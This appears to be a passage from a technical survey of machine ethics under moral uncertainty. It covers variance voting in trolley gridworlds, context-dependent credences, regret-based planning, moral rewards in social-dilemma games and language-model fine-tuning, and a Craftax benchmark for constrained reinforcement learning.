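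If the double trolley problem with X = 10 is the only state, the normalised scores are:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontology | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total at equal credences | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Switching wins with above-average scores from both theories, though it is neither theory's first choice. Multiplying the utilitarian scores by ten no longer changes the result, because σ also grows tenfold.

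The idea comes from philosophy, where Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that equalising variance is the most plausible way to give every person or theory an equal say. Ecoffet and Lehman derive it from Nash voting. Suppose each voter must submit its theory's true scores, but may shift them all by the same amount and rescale them, and each vote uses budget in proportion to its square. Shifting the scores cannot change which action wins, so the voter subtracts the mean, which uses the least budget. It then makes its votes as large as its budget allows, which amounts to dividing by σ. The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed in advance, though in practice it depends on how the agent acts.

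Szabo and colleagues object to normalising in general. If a theory prohibits torture whatever the consequences, its enormous numbers may reflect what its supporters believe about the stakes, and rescaling removes that information. The objection is fair if stakes are comparable across theories, but someone who thinks they are not would reply that the size of the numbers has no meaning outside the theory.

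### Why the variance has to cover many states

The table normalises scores within a single state, which is easy to do by hand but would work poorly in an agent. When a state has only two options, this method always turns a theory's scores into +1 and −1. In the classic trolley problem, the utilitarian vote would then be the same with two people on the track as with ten, and whichever theory had more credence would win.

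Averaging the variance over states avoids this. In the experiments, X varied between 1 and 10. The utilitarian difference between the two options is X − 1, which has a root mean square of about 5.2 over that range, while the deontological difference is always 1. If each episode counts as a single choice, an agent with equal credences diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2. With ten people on the track, a 37% credence in utilitarianism is enough for the agent to divert it.

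Normalising each choice separately can also produce bad sequences of choices. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that several rules that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent has any credence in. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three theories and faces three yes-or-no choices. Each time, saying yes gains 1 according to two of the theories and loses 10 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. If the agent normalises each choice separately, yes wins every time by two votes to one, and the total is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 according to every theory. If it uses one scale for all three choices, it says no each time and the total is 0 according to every theory. Ecoffet and Lehman's version avoids this problem because it uses one scale for the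 whole environment.

The drawback is that the agent's moral trade-offs depend on which situations it met in training. If X had ranged from 1 to 100, the root mean square of the utilitarian difference would have been about 57. By the same arithmetic, an agent with equal credences would let the trolley hit ten people, and would need a credence of about 86% in utilitarianism to save them, even though the two moral theories and the number of people at risk are the same. The designer's choice of training environment therefore sets the scale indirectly.

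### Arrow's theorem and the doomsday option

Voting methods inherit a famous limit. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Ecoffet and Lehman use three of them:

- Non-dictatorship: no single theory, chosen in advance, decides everything.
- Pareto efficiency: if every theory prefers action A to action B, the agent does not choose B.
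- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agent chooses A over B, adding a third option does not make it choose B.

Any deterministic voting system that meets the second and third conditions is a dictatorship. Expected choice-worthiness meets all three when several theories have credence and their scales are fixed, because adding an option doesn't change the other options' scores. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it compares the strength of preferences across theories, which voting systems are supposed to make unnecessary. A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, gives a matching result for normalisation. Every non-dictatorial method that satisfies the Pareto condition violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and can be manipulated by lying about preferences.

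Variance voting meets the Pareto condition. If every theory scores A above B, the weighted total for A must be higher. It fails independence, which Ecoffet and Lehman show by adding an option that both theories regard as terrible to the classic trolley problem. With five people on the main track, the scores are:

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 |
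| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Let the credence in utilitarianism be 0.6. Normalised within this one state, the totals are:

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the doomsday option | 0.20 | −0.20 | |
| With the doomsday option | 0.67 | 0.74 | −1.41 |

The agent flips the switch in the first case and does nothing in the second, although it would never choose doomsday in either. The normalised utilitarian preference for switching shrinks from 2 to about 0.03, because the difference between one victim and five is tiny compared with 300. The deontological preference for doing nothing shrinks only to 0.22. In effect, nearly all of utilitarianism's influence goes towards opposing doomsday.

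A designer could delete the doomsday option before the vote, since both theories rank it last. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third theory that favours doomsday, even with a small credence, would bring the option back into the vote.

To get around the theorem, the agent could also pick a theory at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and follow it. But suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% recommends shutting down the internet permanently. If the agent picks again at every step, it has about a 63% chance of following that theory at least once in 1,000 steps. The method also rules out compromise. Suppose there are two theories, and each one's highest-scoring action gets 100 from that theory and 0 from the other. If a third action gets 99 from both, the agent will still never take it.

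### What the gridworld runs showed

Ecoffet and Lehman built their trolley problems as gridworlds, simulated maps divided into squares. The trolley moves one square at a time, and the agent has to reach the switch before the trolley reaches the fork. Each agent trained for ten million steps and received the credences as an input, so a designer could change them later without retraining the agent. They mapped each agent's behaviour by running it on 300 credences combined with 300 values of X.

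| Question | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does the number of people matter in the classic problem? | No | Yes |
| Does the agent ever choose the compromise in the double problem? | No, apart from minor artefacts | Yes, when credences are similar |
| Does adding doomsday change the choice? | No | Yes, in many cases |

Nash voting fails the first two tests for the same reason. If each voter has a budget of 10 and utilitarianism has a credence of 0.55, the utilitarian can cast 5.5 weighted votes and the deontologist only 4.5. The utilitarian can outvote the deontologist whichever action the deontologist supports, even if the deontologist votes against pushing. Because there is only one decision, neither voter has any reason to save part of its budget.

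Two variations gave the voters reasons to vote less aggressively. In one, each episode contained two classic trolley problems, and the voters did not know how many people the second would involve. They saved votes for the second when few people were at risk in the first, which made the agent's first choice somewhat sensitive to the stakes. In the other variation, each voter trained against opponents whose theory varied. One opponent used an invented "altered deontology" that scored pushing at −1 and switching at −4. The agent then sometimes chose the compromise, which suggests that exact knowledge of the opponent was part of the problem.

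A further experiment tested planning. A guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push. Lying without pushing is pointless, since it breaks a deontological rule and saves nobody. But agents trained with ordinary Q-learning often did exactly that. Q-learning assumes that the best next action by a given theory will follow, so the utilitarian scores for lying assumed a push that the deontologist would then vote down. Ecoffet and Lehman corrected this by updating each score towards

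Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state, s′. With this method, which they call Variance-SARSA, lying without pushing survived only in rare cases that they attribute to unstable training.

The maps come from one training run per variant. Where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman published the map they judged most representative of the equilibrium. Nash voting was less stable than variance voting, and it never settled when they repeated the double trolley problem within an episode. Variance voting settled in nearly every experiment, but they constructed an example in which it cannot. In that example, each of two possible first moves leads to states that change the variances in favour of the other move, so the agent alternates forever. Choosing each move half the time would be stable, and they outline an algorithm that might learn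 to do so.

Small simulated worlds are useful for testing how a decision rule behaves. One clear case is enough to prove that Nash voting can ignore the stakes, and anyone can check the doomsday result with a calculator. But these simulations cannot establish which rule is right. A researcher who calls an agent's refusal to compromise a flaw is judging that the agent ought to compromise, and a deontologist who thinks diverting the trolley is simply wrong may disagree. The scores are also assumptions rather than experimental findings, including the one that makes pushing one man four times as bad as diverting a trolley towards two people.

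Trolley problems leave out much of what makes real decisions hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that they usually assume perfect information about what each act will cause. Researchers have built larger collections of sequential moral problems, including the benchmark *MoralityGym* (2026), but someone still has to decide which answers are good.

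### Credences that depend on the situation

A person may trust utilitarian reasoning in general but distrust it when there is no time to work out the consequences. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let an agent's credence in each moral theory vary with the situation and even with the action. Their firefighting robot is now in a hospital under blockade. One room has an unconscious patient, and the other has insulin that may save many diabetics if the blockade lasts. The robot can predict what happens to the patient, but its forecast about the blockade is unreliable.

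The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the insulin room, it multiplies the utilitarian credence by a reliability factor of 0.1, which gives 0.06, and then rescales both credences so that they add up to 1. Its credence in utilitarianism falls to about 0.13, and its credence in deontology rises to about 0.87. For the patient's room, the credences don't change.

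This has an odd consequence, which Szabo and Modgil prove for a wide class of rules that includes expected choice-worthiness. The robot can choose an action that every theory ranks lower. They give an example with two kinds of utilitarianism, the second of which normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when the rules run out:

| | Credence for insulin room | Score | Credence for patient's room | Score |
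|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the insulin room, but the robot goes to the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women were admitted at a lower rate than men overall but at a higher rate in four of the six largest departments. The overall rate was lower largely because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not necessarily a fault, and that rules that ignore context are too limited.

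The comparison explains the arithmetic but does little to justify the choice. The patient's room scores higher largely because the two-level theory, which happens to use higher numbers, gets more weight there. If the designer subtracts 3 from both two-level scores, which leaves that theory's preferences unchanged, the totals become 1 for the insulin room and 0 for the patient's room, so the robot goes to the insulin room instead. With ordinary credences, which are the same for every action, this shift would change both totals equally and never affect the choice. Credences that differ between actions therefore require the theories to share a zero point as well as a unit.

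### Planning by hypothetical retrospection

All these methods average over possible outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a test adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The planner evaluates a decision in hindsight from each possible outcome, checking whether there would then be grounds for regret. It starts with the transition probabilities, rather than learning by trial and error, and searches for policies that no other policy dominates.

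For every policy and every possible outcome, the program creates an argument that the policy was right. An argument for another policy attacks it, on behalf of a moral theory, if two conditions hold:

- By that theory, the other policy's outcome is better than this one.
- By that theory, the other policy also had the better expected result at the start.

The second condition rules out regret over bad luck. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it can regret missing the chance to save lives, but if it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because it knowingly took a risk worth taking.

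A policy's non-acceptability is the sum, over all the theories, of the probability that the policy ends in an outcome open to attack. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. Designers rank the theories by their confidence in them, with ties allowed, instead of assigning credences. A higher-ranked theory that favours a policy blocks attacks on it from lower-ranked theories. A ranking is easier to state than exact credences, but it cannot show that a designer thinks one theory is only slightly more likely to be right than another.

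The case study concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the small version, waiting for a delivery takes two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals, both survive with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. A utilitarian theory that scores each death at −10 gives stealing an expected score of −5 and waiting −8.4. A second theory, ranked equally with the first, forbids stealing absolutely.

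The utilitarian theory attacks waiting whenever Hal dies, so waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84. The ban attacks stealing in every outcome, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1.0, and Hal should wait. Kolker and colleagues also give a general formula that counts every attacking argument separately. Under that formula, stealing would score 3, because three waiting outcomes attack each stealing outcome. Both methods favor waiting here, but a designer could change the general formula's scores just by dividing the same outcomes more finely.

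The full experiment has twenty ten-minute steps, with a 60% risk of death at each step that Hal goes without insulin. Hal may be caught on the way, and he can leave money for Carla. One moral theory counts Hal's welfare and another counts Carla's.

| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
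| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Both welfare theories and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both welfare theories and a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

The planner now chooses stealing even with the same absolute ban, because the odds have changed. If Hal waits, his chance of surviving all twenty steps is about one in 90 million, so almost every outcome of waiting is open to attack. Adding the ban raises the score for stealing by only 0.128, presumably because Hal usually dies or is caught before he can take the insulin. The planner therefore gives the ban less weight when the theft is less likely to succeed. Someone who thinks the attempt itself is wrong would not accept this. The last row fits this reading, since the larger payment has a 30% chance of falling short and 0.109 plus 30% of 0.128 is 0.147.

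The 0.109 in the first row more likely comes from the danger to Carla, whose expected score of −1.10 corresponds to about an 11% chance of death if each death counts as −10. Kolker and colleagues suggest that it comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. This cannot be right under their own rule, because stealing gives Hal the best expected result, so the theory that counts only his welfare has no ground for attack.

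The planner solved this problem, which has 286 combinations of state and time, in less than a tenth of a second. Its running time would rise quickly on larger problems, because it has to compare all the ways a policy can turn out, and their number may grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. To extend it to larger ones, they suggest sampling possible outcomes or looking only a few steps ahead.

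## Simulated social dilemmas: utilitarian agents among other agents

In a trolley problem only one agent makes decisions, but many agents will have to deal with others that learn and respond. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) had pairs of learning agents play simple games against each other thousands of times. Some agents learned from the points they scored. Others learned from a reward that expressed a moral theory. Computer scientists call this an intrinsic reward because it reflects the agent's own values instead of the game's payoffs.

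### Moral theories as intrinsic rewards

In each round, both agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Write x for the learner's payoff from the round and y for the other agent's. The moral rewards are:

- Utilitarian: x + y.
- Deontological: −5 for defecting against an agent that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Virtue (equality): 1 − |x − y| / (x + y), which is 1 when the payoffs are equal.
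- Virtue (kindness): 5 for cooperating, and 0 for defecting.

A further agent, with mixed virtues, receives a weighted sum of the equality and kindness rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best known of the three games, the rewards are:

| Learner | Other agent | Payoffs (x, y) | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
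| Defects | Cooperates | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A selfish agent gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other agent does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 point but raises the other agent's by 2, so the total always rises by 1. If the agent's reward is the sum of the two payoffs, its best action is therefore to cooperate.

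The other two games weaken the temptation to defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken, each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. A selfish agent therefore gains from defecting only if the other agent cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, each agent gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1, so a selfish agent gains from defecting only if the other agent also defects.

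Cooperating gives the higher total payoff in all three games, whatever the other agent does. A utilitarian agent that learns well will therefore behave exactly like one that cooperates without considering the payoffs, so the two can't be distinguished by their behavior in these games.

### Results for each pairing

Each agent used Q-learning and could see both agents' last moves. A pair played 10,000 rounds, at first choosing at random and then exploring less and less, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times for every pairing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the main outcomes at the end of training were:

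| Pairing | Outcome in every run | Total per round | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents | Both cooperate | 6 | 3 |
| Any one of those four and a selfish agent | Only the selfish agent defects | 5 | 1 |
| Two selfish agents, or a selfish and an equality agent | Both defect | 4 | 2 |

The utilitarian agent produced a higher total than the selfish one, but so did three agents whose rewards did not include the total. Someone who saw only the results could not tell which moral theory the designer had used.

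The equality agent was less successful at its own goal than the other moral agents. In half of the runs, two equality agents ended up defecting against each other, an outcome their reward counts as perfectly equal. The equality agent also exploited the four cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs, defecting while they cooperated. It did this because it had not finished learning. After 50,000 rounds, it always cooperated with the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents, according to the appendix of *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023).

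Mixing equality and kindness in equal parts gave an agent that behaved like the kindness agent and was just as easy to exploit. Based on its immediate reward, the mixed agent should start defecting against defectors once the weight on equality passes about 0.63. In the experiments, it did so only at weights above 0.8, where it behaved like a pure equality agent. No weight the researchers tried gave an agent the advantages of both virtues.

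Selfish agents cooperated more in the other games. Playing with the utilitarian agent, they cooperated in over 40% of runs of the Volunteer's Dilemma and over 55% of runs of the Stag Hunt. These figures probably reflect how the agents learned more than the effect of having a utilitarian partner. Against a constant cooperator, a selfish agent should always defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma and always cooperate in the Stag Hunt, since those choices earn 5 points instead of 4. But every learner begins by acting at random, and against a random partner both actions average exactly 3 points in both games, so a selfish agent's early experience doesn't favor either action.

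The utilitarian reward is also harder to learn from. When agents explored only 5% of the time from the start, pairs of utilitarian agents settled on each of the four combinations of actions in about a quarter of runs. Deontological and kindness agents still learned to cooperate. Their rewards depend directly on the action they choose, whereas a utilitarian agent has to try each action often enough to learn how it affects both players.

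### Is it a failure to be exploited?

When the utilitarian agent cooperates and its selfish partner defects, the agent gets 1 point a round and the partner gets 4. The utilitarian agent prefers this to mutual defection, which gives each of them 2, because the total is 5 instead of 4. An agent that applied maximin to each round's payoffs would defect against a defector, because the lower payoff would be 2 instead of 1. It would cooperate with a cooperator, because the lower payoff would be 3 instead of 1. The Nash product gives no reason to choose either action against a defector, since 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 are both 4. Whether an agent lets others exploit it can therefore depend on the scalarisation function alone.

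A far-sighted utilitarian would also consider whether retaliating might change the selfish agent's behaviour. Each round of retaliation lowers the total by 1, and each later round of mutual cooperation raises it by 1. If future rewards are not discounted, retaliation is worthwhile when the resulting cooperation lasts longer than the retaliation did.

It would probably not have worked on these selfish agents. The appendix reports games against tit for tat, a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's previous move. The selfish agent learned to defect against it in every run, although cooperating would have earned it more points. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, and if tit for tat cooperates first, always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points and always defecting only 4 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 22. The exploitation of moral agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore partly reflects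 how badly the selfish learners respond to incentives.

### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents avoid those who exploited them, as people often can. In each of 30,000 episodes, all 16 agents saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were harsher this time, with 0 for a lone cooperator and 1 each for mutual defection.

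The study added four anti-social types, such as an anti-utilitarian that tries to minimise the total payoff. There were then nine types, including the selfish agent and the four pure moral types. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type.

| Majority type | Agents cooperating at the end | What the selfish agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | about 70% | cooperated about 10% of the time |
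| Kindness | about 70% | mostly defected |
| Deontological | about 60% | mostly defected |
| Equality | lower than the three above | cooperated nearly 40% of the time |

The populations with utilitarian and kind majorities also had among the highest minimum payoffs, averaging about 1.5 per game. Most other populations averaged between 0.5 and 1.

Eleven of the 16 agents (69%) in the utilitarian population had pro-social rewards. The cooperation rate of about 70% is therefore roughly what we would expect if only those agents cooperated, and the selfish agent's low rate supports this reading. A utilitarian majority seems to have produced a good deal of cooperation without leading many other agents to cooperate.

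The deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time, but they preferred partners that consistently defected, and earned fewer game points than any other type. Tennant and colleagues attribute this preference to the reward, which penalises defecting against a cooperator. Because the agents sometimes act at random, they always risk doing this by accident when their partner cooperates, but they cannot break the rule with a partner that always defects. The defectors they chose did very well by exploiting them.

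Simulations are well suited to finding this kind of problem. The loophole was in the formula in 2023, but it had no effect until agents could choose their partners. A designer could fix it by also rewarding agents for choosing cooperative partners, but would then need to run another simulation to check for new loopholes.

### Language models trained on the same rewards

The agents described so far learned small tables or networks from scratch. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used the same approach to fine-tune, or further train, a small 2-billion-parameter version of the open language model Gemma 2.

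The prompt contained the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma and both players' last moves. It called the actions "action1" and "action2", so that the model would not simply recall the famous game. The model's opponent was either tit for tat or another copy of the model that was also learning. The researchers trained it for 1,000 episodes on one of four rewards, with a penalty for any answer that was not one of the two actions:

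- With its own points as the reward, the model learned to defect.
- With both players' points, it learned to cooperate with tit for tat.
- With a penalty of 3 for defecting against a previous cooperator, it almost never did so, and came to cooperate in general, although the reward did not require this.
- With its own points and the same penalty, it cooperated about half of the time, and still avoided defecting against cooperators.

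To test whether a model could unlearn selfishness, one experiment trained it on its own points for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose, but not to the level of models trained on the moral reward throughout. In later tests, the retrained models played broadly like those models but fell further short of the moral goals. This shows that a selfish habit learned over a short period was reversible in one small model, though a longer-held habit might be harder to remove.

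The tests on other games are more revealing, because cooperating does not always produce the highest total. The new games used new names for the actions and a random opponent. The totals for the two players were:

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (training) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
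| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The model trained on the utilitarian reward almost always cooperated, whatever the game. This is a bad mistake in Defective Coordination, because against a random opponent always defecting would bring an average total of 4, while always cooperating brings 1. The deontological model did better by its own standard, since its rule, "do not defect against a cooperator", means the same thing in every game.

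Further tests suggest that the models had partly learned to rely on positions in the table. When the researchers reversed the order of its rows and columns, the models rewarded for their own points appeared more cooperative than the morally trained ones. The policies carried over fairly well when the prompt described the payoffs in words. When the prompt instead described a situation involving a flatmate and cleaning, without payoffs, the models' choices were closer to random.

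The utilitarian reward had therefore made the model cooperative but not utilitarian. This was a risk because cooperative and utilitarian models behave identically in the training game. One remedy would be to train on games like Defective Coordination as well, since a model could then earn the full reward only by comparing total payoffs.

### Larger models and conditional cooperation

More capable models can also cooperate regardless of the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Han, 2026) tested five language models in a ten-round game in which six players decide how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund ends up below a target, a catastrophe may wipe out whatever the players have kept. Four models contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could not improve their payoff. Several correctly identified the action with the higher expected payoff at different levels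 of risk but barely changed their contributions, which suggests that a model able to calculate consequences will not necessarily act on them.

Cooperation also depends on the game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that every model it tested cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, where, the paper notes, players can also cooperate partially.

Other researchers have changed how models are trained. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) first calculates the best choices for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then trains GPT-4o to imitate them. *MoralReason* (2025) rewards the reasoning a model gives about moral dilemmas. On dilemmas unlike those in training, its utilitarian version raised utilitarian alignment from 0.207 to 0.964, and its deontological version raised deontological alignment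 from 0.207 to 0.657. Arth Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that moral rewards made a 27-billion-parameter model behave more steadily under pressure but lowered its accuracy on a standard ethics test by about 11 percentage points.

None of these methods is designed to stop others from exploiting a cooperative agent. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) address that problem in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model rewarded for its own payoff, consistently led language models to play greedily. The greedy models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was too cooperative. One simple alternative is to reward every agent with the sum of all payoffs, as the utilitarian reward does, but agents with a different reward can easily exploit one that cooperates unconditionally.

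They instead used a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on how the agent's recent results compare with what was expected. Training reinforces actions that also benefit the other player when the agent has been doing better than expected, and discourages them when it has been doing worse. The resulting models cooperated with cooperators, punished greedy players and achieved higher total payoffs than models trained the ordinary way. A new learner trained against one of these models learned to cooperate.

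Among selfish learners, an agent that pursues its own payoff and reciprocates may produce more total welfare than an agent rewarded for total welfare. This is awkward for a designer who wants to maximize total welfare, but a utilitarian can choose whichever training method has the best results without giving up the theory. The agent's reward then differs from the total welfare that the designer wants to maximize.

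Exploitation also matters if developers keep the agents that earn the most. When Han simulated this kind of selection in a single group of six, it favoured the model that contributed least, and the group succeeded less often. In larger populations that mixed at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, as long as the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high. Whether generous agents survive depends on how developers group and compare them.

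### Is the sum of two payoffs utilitarian?

Tennant and colleagues use the word "utilitarian" cautiously. In a footnote to their 2023 paper, they define it as describing an agent that tries to maximise the sum of the individual rewards, in contrast with a selfish one. They also describe all their agents as very simplified forms of ethical systems. One reason to accept the label is that the reward is the standard utilitarian formula for two people, with equal weights and payoffs standing for welfare.

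Adding the two agents' payoffs makes sense only if the payoffs are comparable, which is an assumption built into the games. Suppose we triple the learner's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and leave the other agent's alone. Against a cooperator, defecting now gives a total of 12 + 1 = 13, and cooperating gives 9 + 3 = 12. Against a defector, the totals are 8 for defecting and 7 for cooperating. The utilitarian agent should now always defect.

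A payoff table also gives the consequences of every action in advance. Outside a game, a utilitarian agent would have to observe or estimate what others gain and lose, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge. An agent following the deontological rule only has to remember the other agent's last move. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes combining predefined moral rewards with reward models learned from data, which might help supply the missing estimates.

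The three games of 2023 also avoid the cases in which utilitarianism is most controversial, because the highest total never requires one player to take advantage of another. The version of Chicken used to test the language models does include such a case. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives each player 2 points, while defecting gives the defector 4 and the other player 1. A utilitarian should defect, since the total is 5 rather than 4, but the deontological rule forbids it. The model trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated anyway, so its behaviour there was closer to the deontological rule.

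The most serious omission is the effect on people outside the game. Two companies that agree to keep prices high are cooperating in the game's sense, and an agent rewarded with the sum of their profits would help them do it. Utilitarians would also count the harm to customers, which the payoff table leaves out.

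## Benchmarks: how ethical behaviour is measured

Researchers tested the civil commuter, the trolley agents and the Prisoner's Dilemma players in small environments they had built themselves, and judged each by a different measure. Their results therefore cannot show which way of training an ethical agent works best. A benchmark makes such comparisons possible by fixing the tasks and the measure in advance.

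In their systematic review, Vishwanath and colleagues called benchmarking ethical agents an open problem, although they found that papers on reinforcement learning and ethics had become much more common since 2020. Researchers mostly added ethics as an extra reward, a constraint, or the benefit of a whole group of agents. Most did not state who had decided what counted as right. Vishwanath and colleagues warned against "anecdotal ethics", in which developers build a method around their own moral judgments.

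Researchers who compare their ethical agent only with one that has no ethical reward can show that the reward made a difference, but not that a cruder method, such as a fixed penalty, would have done worse. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare several training methods on the same tasks. One adds moral rules to a survival game, and the other is a collection of trolley problems.

### Three rules for a survival game

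Singh and colleagues used Craftax, a fast computer game in which an agent gathers resources, develops better tools and tries to stay alive on maps that change from one episode to the next. An agent rewarded only for progress may cut down every tree it finds and hunt harmless animals, since both slightly raise its score. The researchers wrote three rules, each intended to forbid something that pays:

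- No Killing: the agent must not kill cows, bats or snails, which are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
- Sustainability: the agent may take 8 units of wood in an episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- Proportional Force: the agent must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five squares away. Closer kills count as self-defence.

They trained agents to follow each rule in four ways.

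- Fixed penalty: each violation subtracts 10 from the game reward. In some versions the episode also ends, either at the first violation or at the fourth.
- Weighted sum: the agent has separate rewards for the game and for ethics, and the researchers try five weights on ethics, from 0.1 to 10.
- Lagrangian constraint: the designer sets a limit on the average number of violations per episode. During training, the penalty for a violation rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.
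- Per-episode budget: the agent maximises expected scalarised returns (ESR), so the program scores each episode before averaging.

The score for an episode under the budget rule is

u = g(v) × R − c × v

where R is the game return, v is the number of violations and c is a small charge for each one. The factor g(v) is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 once it goes over. With a budget of one violation and a charge of 1, an episode with a game return of 34 scores:

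| Violations | g(v) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 32.9 |
| 2 | 0.002 | −1.9 |

A second violation removes nearly everything the agent earned in that episode. Singh and colleagues call the rule non-compensatory, because good episodes are not supposed to make up for a bad one. The term is slightly too strong, since the agent still maximises the average of these scores and will accept a rare bad episode if the gains elsewhere are large enough. If a habit raised the score of every episode by 0.5 but led to a second violation in one episode in a hundred, the agent would adopt it, because the expected loss is only about 0.35 per episode.

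The study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three per setting. Singh and colleagues then tested all the agents in the same version of the game, with no penalties or early endings, for about 2,400 episodes per setting. They counted every creature an agent killed, because the game's achievement record counts each type of creature only once per episode. In that record, an agent that killed ten cows would look the same as one that killed a single cow.

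### The same averages, different worst episodes

Without ethical training, the agent earned about 37 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Reducing violations to close to zero lowered every method's return by between 5 and 6 points, or about 16%. When Singh and colleagues plotted average return against average violations, the results for all four methods fell along the same curve.

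They had expected this, because a weighted sum trades one average against the other and, with the right weight, already does as well on the two averages as any method can. If a new method had seemed to beat it on those averages, the most likely explanation would have been that the weighted sum was badly tuned.

The differences appear when the violations are sorted by episode. These are the results under No Killing for three agents with similar returns, with the killings per 100 episodes worked out from the published shares:

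| | Weighted sum | Lagrangian | ESR budget of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 35.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| Episodes with any killing | 76% | 48% | 56% |
| Episodes with more than one | 13.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Killings per 100 episodes | about 92 | about 49 | about 56 |
| Average in the worst tenth of episodes | 2.20 | 1.14 | 1.04 |

The ESR agent kept to its budget in 99.6% of episodes and never killed three creatures in a single episode. It scored 2.9 points lower than the unconstrained agent, and the Lagrangian agent scored 2.7 points lower. The difference between the ESR and Lagrangian agents is well within the margin of error.

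The gap between 1.04 and 1.14 is statistically solid but small, and it comes from about nine episodes in a thousand. The Lagrangian agent had also been trained towards a different target. It had to average at most half a killing per episode, which it did, but it had no limit for single episodes.

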